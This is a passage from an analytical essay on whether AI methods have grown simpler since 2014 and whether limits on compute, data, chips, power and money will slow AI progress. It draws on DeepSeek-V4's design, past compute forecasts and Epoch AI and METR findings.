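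Whether methods have become simpler depends on the task, even within vision. Finding objects within an image was still complicated in 2014. R-CNN, a leading method from that year, used one program to propose about 2,000 regions, a neural network to describe each region, a separate classifier for every type of object and another model to adjust the boxes around the objects. In 2020, Facebook researchers showed that a network built around a transformer could output the boxes directly.

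The end date also matters, because GPT-3 (2020) may have been close to the simplest point for leading language models. OpenAI trained it to predict text and released it without the fine-tuning stages that are now standard. Comparing 2014 with 2020 therefore supports premise 3 much more than comparing 2020 with 2026 does.

### One architecture for many kinds of data

Until about 2017, researchers usually chose a different kind of network for each kind of data. They used convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, for vision and recurrent networks for language. Quanta Magazine's *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?* reports that the Vision Transformer, which Google researchers presented in 2021, was nearly identical to the language transformer of 2017. The researchers cut each image into squares, typically 16 pixels on a side, and treated the squares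 as tokens. The model classified images with over 90 percent accuracy, far better than the researcher who started the project had expected.

By the start of 2022, purely convolutional networks barely made the top ten on ImageNet. Researchers had also used transformers to generate faces and, as one component among others, to predict the structure of proteins. *AI progress* (2022), a talk to a committee of the US National Academy, summarised the decade as a convergence on "an increasingly common, universal set of tools" and described AI research as changing from an artisanal science into an industrial process.

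The convergence was incomplete even then. The best system on ImageNet combined transformers with convolutions, and the computer scientist Atlas Wang told Quanta Magazine that future models were more likely to use both than to abandon convolutions. Transformers also needed more computing power in pretraining before they could beat the alternatives. Convolutional networks are designed around the fact that nearby pixels belong together, so they don't have to learn it.

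Since then, the transformer has split into many variants. Full attention compares each token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model in which three out of four layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which needs less computation. These layers keep a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens. For each new token, the network looks up what the summary already holds under that token's key, compares it with the new value and adds only the difference, while old information gradually fades. The developers chose this method over one from Alibaba's Qwen3-Next after it did better in their own tests.

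Recurrent networks also kept a running summary, so transformers now include part of what they replaced. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is based on the same method. There are fewer families of architecture than in 2014, but more designs within the main one.

In 2022, Gwern expected simplification to go further. He noted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that networks without attention were becoming competitive, and suggested that differences between architectures disappear at scale, so developers might as well use the simplest one. In later notes on the essay, he conceded that such networks have remained clearly worse and that developers don't use them.

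### Sutton's Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for simple methods is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. It can be set out as follows:

1. Computing gets cheaper exponentially, so over a period a little longer than a typical research project, far more of it becomes available.
2. Researchers who build their own knowledge of a subject into a system get better results at first.
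3. In the long run, the built-in knowledge stops helping and makes it harder to use more computing power.
4. Search and learning keep improving as computing power grows.
5. So general methods based on search and learning eventually win, and researchers should build in less of what they know.

Sutton supports this with the histories of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because the losing approach satisfies researchers and reflects what they have spent years learning.

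Gwern's memories of the 2010s fit this pattern. Rereading old papers in 2022, he found "Rube Goldberg contraptions of a dozen components" that produced a small improvement and that nobody used again. Other papers described carefully engineered text generators that only slightly outperformed an unmodified GPT model. He had once been enthusiastic about automated searches for better network designs, but concluded that developers would have gained more by using the compute to scale up a standard model. His examples come from his own notes, not a systematic sample.

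He also noticed cases that point the other way. Some early papers had the right general idea, such as training one model on several kinds of data, but lacked the data and compute to make it work, and a tweaked convolutional network outperformed their models. This is consistent with Sutton's argument, since he expects general methods to win only in the long run. But researchers can't tell from his argument how long to wait, and the more specialised system may be better until enough compute is available.

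Sutton's first example is less clear than he suggests. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched enormous numbers of positions, but its designers also gave it thousands of hand-chosen features for judging them. Shortly after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that convolutional networks have human knowledge built in too, because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in an image. In his view, human ingenuity had moved into the design of the networks.

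The lesson holds up well in the cases here as a claim about knowledge of a particular subject. AlphaZero has no hand-coded knowledge of ladders, and a language model has no handwritten rule for French adjectives. But the methods can still have many parts, because a developer who builds in no knowledge of language can still need an elaborate system to train a large network.

### The stages of a 2026 model

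DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) shows how elaborate such a system can be. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was among the leading open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to use. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. To produce it, DeepSeek did the following:

1. It collected more than 32 trillion tokens, filtered out automatically generated and templated web pages, and added mathematics, code, many languages and long documents such as scientific papers.
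2. It pretrained the model on passages of about 4,000 tokens, then 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. It began with full attention and switched to a selective kind partway through.
3. During a middle phase, it added data from models carrying out tasks with tools.
4. It trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each specialist first learned from chosen examples and then went through reinforcement learning.
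5. For tasks that a program can't check, it gave a model written grading criteria and trained it to grade answers as well as to write them.
6. It trained a single final model to imitate more than ten specialists. The final model wrote its own answers, and training moved its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist.

Post-training also taught the model to work with some of its parameters stored in only four bits each, which makes it cheaper to run.

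Other developers follow similar steps. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with only 2.8 billion active parameters that still went through six stages, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Its developers also averaged several versions trained on different mixtures of data. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger Korean model whose developers selected the best 10 trillion of 20 trillion tokens and merged twelve specialist models into one.

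Much of the human judgement in these systems now goes into the data and the training tasks. People decide which documents to remove, which fields get a specialist model and what a good answer should contain. DeepSeek-V4's written criteria for grading answers cover far more kinds of task than a phrase-based translator's handwritten rules for word order, but people still design them by hand.

### How far the architecture has moved

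DeepSeek still calls its model a transformer, but has changed most parts of the 2017 design.

| Part | Transformer, 2017 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Compares each token with all the others it is allowed to see | Two kinds of compressed attention in alternate layers, plus full detail for the last 128 tokens |
| Processing of each token after attention | One network that handles every token | 384 small expert networks, of which six handle each token, plus one that handles all of them |
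| Connections between layers | Adds each layer's input to its output | Four parallel streams of values, mixed between layers |
| Training target | The next token | The next token and the one after it |
| Optimizer | Adam | Muon for most parameters, a version of Adam for the rest |

The compressed attention merges what the model has stored about neighbouring tokens. In one kind of layer, every four tokens share one entry, so a text of a million tokens has 250,000 entries. A scoring step that needs little compute ranks these, and the model uses only the 1,024 highest-scoring ones. In the other kind of layer, every 128 tokens share an entry, which leaves about 7,800, and the model uses all of them.

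The mixing of the four streams needed a mathematical constraint. If each of the model's 61 layers enlarged the signal by just 10 percent, it would grow about 335-fold by the end (1.1^61). DeepSeek therefore forces the numbers in each row and column of the mixing table to add up to 1. In a simplified case with two streams holding the values 10 and 2, and a table with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), the result is:

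0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4

Mixing leaves the total at 12, so it can't make the signal explode. To find a table that satisfies the constraint, the software rescales the rows and columns in turn, 20 times.

DeepSeek's engineers call their design "relatively complex". They say they kept many components that had worked in early tests to reduce risk, and that they plan to pare the design down to its essentials. Some of the complexity may therefore be unnecessary, but nobody has yet shown which parts could be removed.

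Most of the attention machinery exists to reduce computation and storage. With a million tokens of text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the computation per token and 10 percent of the stored data that its predecessor V3.2 needed. Full attention takes so much computation on long texts that a method which in principle only saves computation can determine whether a model can do the task in practice. A defender of premise 3 could argue that a plain transformer would reach similar abilities with more compute, and that may be true for short texts.

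DeepSeek also simplified some things. Chatbots often use a separate small model for side jobs such as deciding whether to search the web or giving the conversation a title. DeepSeek-V4 does these jobs itself when the software adds a special marker to the text. The same network also writes and grades open-ended answers, which removed the need for a separate grading model. Methods are still being simplified as they were in Go, but complexity is growing faster elsewhere.

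### The machinery around training

A network this large has to be trained on many chips, and the chips waste time whenever they wait for data from one another. DeepSeek wrote a program that divides the experts into groups, so that chips can calculate with one group while they send the data for the next. In ordinary use, the model runs 1.5 to 1.7 times faster with this program than with strong alternatives. DeepSeek also rewrote many basic operations so that the same input always gives the same output, down to the last bit. Otherwise, tiny rounding differences would make it hard to find out why a training run went wrong.

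Some of this engineering affects what the model learns. Machines often fail or switch to more urgent work while a model is writing its answers for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's software records every token as the model produces it, so an interrupted answer can continue from where it stopped. Restarting interrupted answers would skew the training data toward short ones and teach the model to write less, because long answers are more likely to be interrupted. If each 1,000 tokens carry a 1 percent risk of interruption, an answer of 1,000 tokens finishes uninterrupted 99 percent of the time, and one of 100,000 tokens only 37 percent (0.99^100).

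To train models that use tools, DeepSeek built a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of isolated virtual computers at once. The later stages of training depend on this platform, but the description of the core algorithm includes nothing like it.

Some developers share this work. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), Moonshot published its fast attention code, a library for communication between experts, and tools for running agents at scale. Sharing makes the work easier for the next team, although the first team still had to do it.

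AlexNet also depended on work outside its own code. Karpathy credits its success to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, built the image search that supplied the first labels, and set up the online marketplace where people corrected those labels. He calls these contributions the "dark matter" of progress. Comparing only the code of the final networks from 2012 and 2026 omits such contributions in both years.

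### Twenty-one changes to a small model

A public contest for small models is a useful check on whether large companies add complexity simply because they have many engineers. Contestants train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as they can on eight graphics processors. They cut the time from 45 minutes to about 3 with 21 separate innovations, which affected nearly every part of the process, including the optimizer, the attention, the numerical precision and the version of the underlying software library.

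If all the changes had contributed equally, each would have made training about 14 percent faster, since 1.14 to the 21st power is roughly 15. So even at a small scale, nobody found one simple idea that accounted for most of the speedup. Some changes carried over to much larger models. For example, DeepSeek used the Muon optimizer, which became known through this contest, for V4.

The contest rewards only speed, though, so it encourages people to add any trick that saves a few seconds. The simple version still reaches the same loss in 45 minutes. The record is good evidence that efficient training has many parts, but weaker evidence that a model's abilities depend on them.

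### The software around a finished model

A finished model also needs software, often called a harness, to pass it information, run its tools and control what it remembers. The harness can greatly affect a model's score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

The benchmark squares a model's efficiency relative to people, which may make this gap look larger than it is. If the model had solved every level with the standard harness, a score of 62.7 percent would mean that it used about 26 percent more actions than people did. We can't tell from the overall score whether it was somewhat inefficient on every level or failed some levels completely. Either way, a forecaster who had only a description of the network could not have known which of the two scores to expect.

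A simple harness can be effective. For its coding tests, DeepSeek gave V4 two tools, one to run commands and one to edit files, and let it take up to 500 steps. Simple rules about memory can also be important. DeepSeek's previous model discarded its earlier reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, so it had to work out again where it was in the task. V4 keeps its reasoning during tasks that involve tools. But some agent software passes tool results to the model as user messages, and V4 may then lose this benefit.

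### How much theory the systems need

Building a good translation program once required some knowledge of linguistics, and writing a strong Go program required knowledge of Go. Developers now need much less of both.

Newer models are harder to explain than the systems they replaced. An engineer could trace a phrase-based translator's mistake to the entry that caused it, but a transformer's knowledge is spread over billions of parameters. It took a separate study to show that the Vision Transformer connects distant parts of an image from its first layer, while convolutional networks start with small details and build up.

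Developers don't fully understand their training methods either. DeepSeek's loss sometimes jumped during training. Its engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert networks, which the method of choosing experts seemed to make worse. By experiment, they found two remedies that worked. One chooses the experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters, and the other caps certain values at 10. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the principles behind both as "insufficiently understood". Earlier researchers similarly found the exponents of scaling laws by experiment, without a theory to explain them.

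### A separate answer for each sense

The table applies the five senses to the same cases. The last column starts with GPT-3 because it was such a plain system.

| Sense of "simpler" | Translation since 2014 | Image recognition since 2014 | AlphaGo to AlphaZero | Leading language models since GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hand-designed parts for each task | Yes, by far | Yes for finding objects, hardly for labelling images | Yes, by far | Mixed: few parts serve a single task, but there are more parts in total |
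| Fewer architectures across tasks | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No, variants have multiplied |
| Shorter core algorithm | Yes | About the same | Yes | No |
| Less theory needed | Less to build, more to explain | About the same | Less to build, more to explain | No |
| Less engineering in total | Probably not | No | Unclear | No |

Premise 3 is therefore right about hand-designed parts for each task, and mostly right about the number of architectures if we count families, not variants. The core algorithm became shorter in translation and Go, but has grown again in the largest language models. Whether the theory became simpler depends on whether we mean the theory needed to build the systems or to explain them. The premise is wrong about total engineering, so it can't support the stronger claim that the methods did not become more sophisticated.

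The failure on engineering also affects step 4. If large training runs work only because many small inventions keep them stable and affordable, then the number of those inventions has grown along with compute and data. Predicting results from compute and data alone therefore assumes that engineers will solve each problem that a larger scale creates. So far they have, which is one reason the assumption is easy to overlook.

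## Whether progress must slow when inputs stop growing

If growth in compute and data drove past progress, and that growth can't continue, then progress should slow. Researchers have argued this repeatedly since 2018, often estimating when the growth would have to end. We can now check those estimates against what happened.

### How long anyone could afford tenfold growth

In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used for the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. It was doubling every three and a half months, or growing about tenfold a year.

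Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long anyone could pay for this. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million in compute, including preliminary runs. Compute was getting cheaper much more slowly than its use was growing, so the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.13 to 1.39 years. He assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. That is 2,000 times $10 million, or 3.3 tenfold increases:

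3.3 × 1.13 ≈ 3.7 years

3.3 × 1.39 ≈ 4.6 years

By this estimate, companies could sustain the trend only until sometime between early 2022 and early 2023. A government willing to spend $200 billion could sustain it for five or six years, and chips a thousand times cheaper than expected would add three or four more. Carey stressed that these were upper limits.

The tenfold yearly growth in compute ended almost at once. GPT-3 came out two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero and used only about twice as much compute, whereas the trend would have meant several hundred times as much. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had told a committee of the US Congress that he expected the trend to last another five years, so his forecast was much further off than Carey's.

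But growth in compute may not have slowed. AlphaGo Zero was an unusually large experiment for its time, so a trend line that ends on it is too steep. In Epoch AI's longer record, compute grew by a factor of only four to five a year. Carey was right that tenfold growth couldn't last, but slower growth was enough to produce GPT-4 and its successors.

Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that if compute had been growing faster than people realised, they had overestimated both how much progress a given amount of compute growth produces and how long the growth could last. He thought we should expect progress to slow fairly soon, and to be "underwhelmed by how far along we are when the slowdown hits".

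He considered this the default reading because people in other fields treat rapidly rising inputs as bad news. Drug companies, for example, worry that they spend exponentially more on research while the number of new drugs stays about the same. Anyone reading the AI figures differently would need a good argument.

One argument was that AI might reach some critical amount of compute before compute stopped growing. Carey had calculated, using a median estimate of the brain's computing power, that simulating a human brain for eighteen years would take about 5.7e26 FLOP. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make this argument convincing. Grok 4 used nearly that much compute without matching all of an adult's abilities. This supports his doubt but isn't decisive, because Carey's comparison assumed an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person does.

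The slowdown Garfinkel expected has not happened. Epoch AI found strong evidence on three of four measures that progress had sped up, and that reasoning models were improving two to three times faster than other models. On its Capabilities Index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

### The price of a lower error rate

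*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) drew on 1,058 papers on tasks such as image recognition and translation to estimate how much more compute it took to reduce errors. On ImageNet, the compute needed rose with about the 9th power of performance, so halving the error rate would take 2^9, or about 500, times as much. The uncertainty range was from the 7th power to the 14th.

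Estimating compute from the hardware used and the length of training gave an exponent of about 14. Reducing the ImageNet error rate from 11.5 percent, the best at the time, to 5 percent would then take:

(11.5 / 5)^14 ≈ 116,000 times the compute

This agrees with Thompson and colleagues' published projection of about 100,000 times the compute, at a cost of roughly $100 billion. A different curve that fitted the past data about as well gave a cost of 10^19 dollars. The researchers didn't expect anyone to pay either amount, and concluded that deep learning would have to become far more efficient or stop improving.

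For image recognition, their curve looks plausible. Vision Transformers had passed 90 percent accuracy by 2022. That improvement was small enough that it would need only about seven times the compute on the steeper estimate.

The forecast for the field as a whole was much less accurate. Developers moved to language models, where more compute brought new uses and eventually large revenues, instead of continuing to pay for slightly lower error rates on ImageNet. Steep costs on one benchmark show that spending on it will become a poor use of money, but developers may still have better uses for that money.

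Thompson and colleagues also thought existing methods were far from the best possible, because in theory the compute needed could grow with only the 4th power of performance. They estimated that three years of improvements in algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute, or a factor of about 2.2 a year. Most later estimates for language models are higher.

### A model that costs more than the economy

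*AI and Compute*, a January 2022 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, extended OpenAI's trend into the 2020s. It calculated that if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, a single model would cost more than the yearly output of the US economy by June 2026. If the price of compute halved every two years, the date would only move to May 2027.

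Chips would run out even sooner. By the end of 2025, training one model would take every graphics processor in every data centre for three years. Even if CSET had underestimated the supply tenfold, this would happen only a year later, because demand would be growing tenfold a year.

CSET also pointed to the time chips lose waiting for data from one another. Each copy of one model with 530 billion parameters took up 280 graphics processors, and larger models would need more chips and lose more time.

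Methods seemed to be improving too slowly to make up for a slowdown in compute growth. By 2018, better methods had reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25, while the compute used in the largest experiments had grown 300,000-fold. CSET thought that the slowdown "may have already begun" and expected developers to rely more on efficiency and on adapting existing models to particular uses.

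CSET was right that the trend would break, and it expected progress to slow rather than stop. Its estimate of GPT-4's compute was also good. It assumed a model 100 times larger than GPT-3, which would need about 3.9e25 FLOP and cost around $200 million. Epoch AI estimates that the actual GPT-4 used 2.1e25 FLOP.

CSET underestimated how much further developers would scale up training. Compute for the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Many engineering improvements, such as DeepSeek's method of sending data while the chips keep calculating, have since made the traffic between chips manageable.

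The prediction about efficiency has been more accurate recently. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5 to 25 percent since the start of the year. They attributed this and similar gains to reasoning models, and noted that developers achieved them mostly without larger training runs.

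### Beginner's gains

Also in 2022, a first-year PhD student argued on an online forum that AI had enjoyed the equivalent of a novice weightlifter's early gains, and had now used them up. The argument covered three kinds of gain:

- **Hardware.** Chips were improving more slowly, and the largest training runs already cost around $10 million. Developers could not increase the size of models another thousandfold, because nobody would yet spend billions of dollars on a run.
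- **Software.** Programming tools had made training so easy that better tools would no longer speed up much research.
- **Research.** The important ideas behind recent systems, including the transformer, dated from 2018 or earlier. Most of them had simply let developers use more chips.

The word "yet" turned out to matter. By Epoch AI's estimate, training costs rise 3.5 times a year. Starting from $10 million in 2022, that rate gives:

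$10 million × 3.5^4 ≈ $1.5 billion in 2026

No developer publishes the real cost of its latest runs, so this is only a rough indication. But total spending has clearly passed the level that seemed implausible. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

A reader accepted the post's premise but questioned its conclusion. If developers had achieved so much without fundamental advances, fewer might be needed than people had assumed. One could allow several more years of improvement. The student's argument therefore made each new idea seem more valuable, even though it also made new ideas seem less likely to arrive soon.

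Reasoning models fit this reply fairly well, since a new use of old reinforcement learning methods led to about two years of rapid gains. Still, the reply is no reason to expect the next such discovery by any particular date.

Another reader pointed out that someone who expects little progress for the next few years, but doesn't change their date for human-level AI, must expect very fast progress afterwards.

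### What the missed slowdown shows

These forecasts rest on two claims: that progress depends on growing inputs, and that the growth will end by some date. Inputs usually kept growing past that date, at least fast enough to keep producing better models. That doesn't refute the first claim, because someone who underestimated how much companies would spend could still be right that progress depends on the spending.

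The errors do show that it is hard to predict when limits will be reached. Carey based his $20 billion ceiling on what the largest technology companies then spent on research. But spending depends partly on results, and impressive models attracted investment that his calculation left out. Spending can't keep growing this way forever, since no company can spend more than the world produces. While results keep improving, though, a ceiling based on current budgets is likely to be too low.

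The inference also needs a third claim, which its defenders often leave unstated, that nothing else will speed up enough to compensate. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 despite probably using less training compute, so a slowdown in one input doesn't guarantee a slowdown in results. Whether results slow depends on how much that input contributed and whether the other contributions also depend on it.

### How much progress would slow

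An illustration can put rough numbers on this. Suppose training compute grows 5 times a year and better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3 a year. Effective compute then grows 15 times a year. If each tenfold increase in effective compute brings the same amount of progress, we can measure the pace with logarithms. Compute contributes:

log 5 / log 15 = 0.70 / 1.18 ≈ 59 percent

If compute growth slows to a factor of 2 a year but methods keep improving at the old rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 6 a year, and progress continues at 66 percent of its former pace. If the improvement in methods also slows, in proportion to compute growth, the pace falls to 43 percent.

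| Case | Compute, per year | Methods, per year | Effective compute, per year | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth | 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 100% |
| Compute slows, methods don't | 2 times | 3 times | 6 times | 66% |
| Both slow in proportion | 2 times | 1.6 times | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Compute stops growing, methods don't slow | 1 | 3 times | 3 times | 41% |
| Both stop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

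An advance that would take four years at the recent pace would take six years at 66 percent of that pace and more than nine at 43 percent. Methods would have to improve 7.5-fold a year to avoid any slowdown in the second row.

The starting rates are uncertain, especially for methods. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth in compute at about 4 times a year and cites an estimate of about 6 times a year for improvement in methods. With those figures, a fall in compute growth to 2 times a year would reduce progress to 78 percent of its starting pace if methods kept improving at the same rate, and to 50 percent if they slowed in proportion.

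The larger question is whether methods would slow too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that they would, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Their model says that the efficiency of methods, A, improves at this yearly rate:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Here E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra experiments help, and β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as methods improve. The growth rate of A can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If experimental compute grows half as fast, methods eventually improve half as fast, as in the table's third row.

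Whitfill and colleagues applied this to METR's time horizons, using OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown would delay the first model with a 50 percent chance of completing a month-long task from 2029 to 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

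Whitfill and colleagues also tested one assumption of the model, that time horizon rises as a power of training compute when methods stay the same. Across different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, a shared straight line on logarithmic axes explained about 91 percent of the variation within each set of results. They don't consider the result decisive, because the largest models fell somewhat below the line and two families aren't much evidence.

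Gundlach and colleagues identified methods whose advantage grows with compute, which is another reason to expect progress in methods to slow. Developers will gain less from these methods if compute stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute could also prevent researchers from discovering methods that help only at large scale.

### When AI does more of the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that experiments limit research and that extra labour doesn't help. If AI systems can do much of the research, better methods could partly make up for slower growth in compute.

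METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on November 5, 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, mostly to assist its researchers.

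This is some evidence that progress in methods can speed up without faster growth in compute. It is weaker evidence that this could happen if compute growth fell, because Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year and the company never had to manage with less growth. METR also warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80 percent figure.

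METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the investigation.

### Text and training time

Forecasts beyond 12 months depend on the supply of each input. In 2024, Epoch AI examined power, chip production, data and the unavoidable delays in moving information through a training run. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. That is about 400 times the compute used for Grok 4, an increase that would take a little over four years if compute grew 4 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* later found continued growth feasible across all the main inputs, but listed regulation, a change in investors' mood and shortages of chips or energy as reasons it might stop.

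Developers could run short of text before other inputs. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, cites an Epoch AI estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that developers would use them up between 2026 and 2032. Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic. If datasets grew 3.7 times a year from that size, they would pass 300 trillion tokens in less than two years.

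A shortage might matter less than these numbers suggest. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, increasing a dataset from 36 trillion to 300 trillion tokens lowers the loss by only about 0.012, roughly half the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. This extrapolates far beyond the data used to fit the formula, but it suggests that adding ordinary text already helps little at this scale. Developers also rely increasingly on synthetic text and reinforcement learning, which are limited by the supply of suitable tasks and of compute to attempt them.

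Training time has a clearer limit. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. Leading developers should reach that limit around 2027, but could reach it as early as 2025 or as late as 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times, unless developers used even more chips at once. In the illustration, this slower growth would reduce progress to 88 percent of its original pace if methods kept improving at the same rate.

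### Power and chips

If past trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips and 9 gigawatts of power and cost $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, which reported on an April 2025 paper by Epoch AI. Epoch AI thought power was the most likely of these to run short.

Data centre construction has kept up so far. The largest sites now approach one gigawatt of power, and a developer can build one that size in about two years. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

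Chip production is growing more slowly than training compute. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between generations of chips. Memory also limits production, since every chip needs enough of it to hold its share of the model.

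Leading developers can still grow faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose they have 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

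20% × (4/3)^5 ≈ 84%

After five years, they would have almost nothing left to take. Other leading developers also want more chips, so the room for growth could run out sooner. The price of renting a graphics processor rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which is already a sign of a shortage.

Developers also have to use some of the new chips to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, which leaves less compute for training. Efficiency gains make up part of the shortfall. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

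### Money

Spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, which is almost 1 percent of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that, by the third quarter of 2026, five of the largest buyers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, would together spend more on capital projects than their businesses bring in. They would then have to borrow, use savings or raise money from investors to keep increasing their spending.

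Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, growth of 4 times a year would require total spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Carey made the same argument in 2018 about a faster trend. It is stronger now because spending is large compared with the whole economy, not just with one company's budget.

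Compute could keep growing after that limit was reached, because the performance chips deliver per dollar now grows by a factor of about 1.49 each year. A developer that spent the same amount on every training run could therefore still increase its compute at that rate. In the illustration, progress would continue at about 55 percent of its recent pace if methods kept improving as before, and at about 25 percent if their improvement slowed in proportion to compute growth.

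## Whether to expect dramatic qualitative change

Step 5 of the argument is that we have no reason to expect dramatic qualitative change, because growth in inputs explains past progress. This conclusion would not follow even if the first four steps were true. Dramatic change can mean three different things, and steady growth in inputs is evidence against only one of them.

### A jump, a fast rise and a threshold

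In a sudden jump, AI improves within days or weeks by as much as it previously did in years. In a fast but smooth rise, each month's improvement follows from the trend, but the trend is steep. At a threshold, a smooth and perhaps slow rise begins to have much larger effects.

Suppose a person charges $40 for an hour of office work. The table shows three ways the cost of having AI do the same work might fall.

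| Year | Halves every year | Falls tenfold every year | Halves every year, with one jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| 1 | $100 | $20 | $100 |
| 2 | $50 | $2 | $2.50 |
| 3 | $25 | $0.20 | $1.25 |

If the cost halves every year, employers have little reason to switch for the first two years. During the third, AI becomes cheaper than the person and many employers may switch at once, even though the cost is falling no faster than before. If the cost falls tenfold every year, AI becomes cheaper after about eight months. Both trends are equally smooth, and only the last column departs from its trend.

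A long record of smooth progress from familiar methods is some reason to doubt the last column. A developer who trains a known design with slightly more compute usually gets a slightly better system. But the record is also compatible with a steep trend, and it doesn't show where the thresholds are. To predict the change in the third year, a forecaster would have to know the $40 threshold as well as the trend.

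### Gleave's case against a jump

In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Adam Gleave said he thought a jump was extremely unlikely but a very fast rise was plausible. He doubted a jump partly because compute and techniques grow gradually, and partly because developers will probably have trained other systems that are almost as capable before they train a very capable one.

He considered some exceptions. If funding for AI collapsed while chips kept improving, progress could surge when the funding returned. Developers might also build so many specialised systems that the last few complete a set able to do everything, and the full set would be worth much more than half of it. He thought this unlikely too, because people could do whatever the unfinished set could not.

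Gleave gave only a 10 to 20 percent chance that small variants of 2019 techniques would lead to general AI, meaning AI that can do roughly what people can. He gave a 40 to 50 percent chance that a typical researcher of the time could understand a description of general AI without much trouble. This broader possibility allows completely different algorithms but no deep new theory. He gave the remaining half or so to something radically different. Existing systems had poor memory, transferred little from one task to another and needed enormous numbers of examples. Deep learning also seemed to be slowing down, and AI had already been through several fashions, so it would be surprising if the current one were right.

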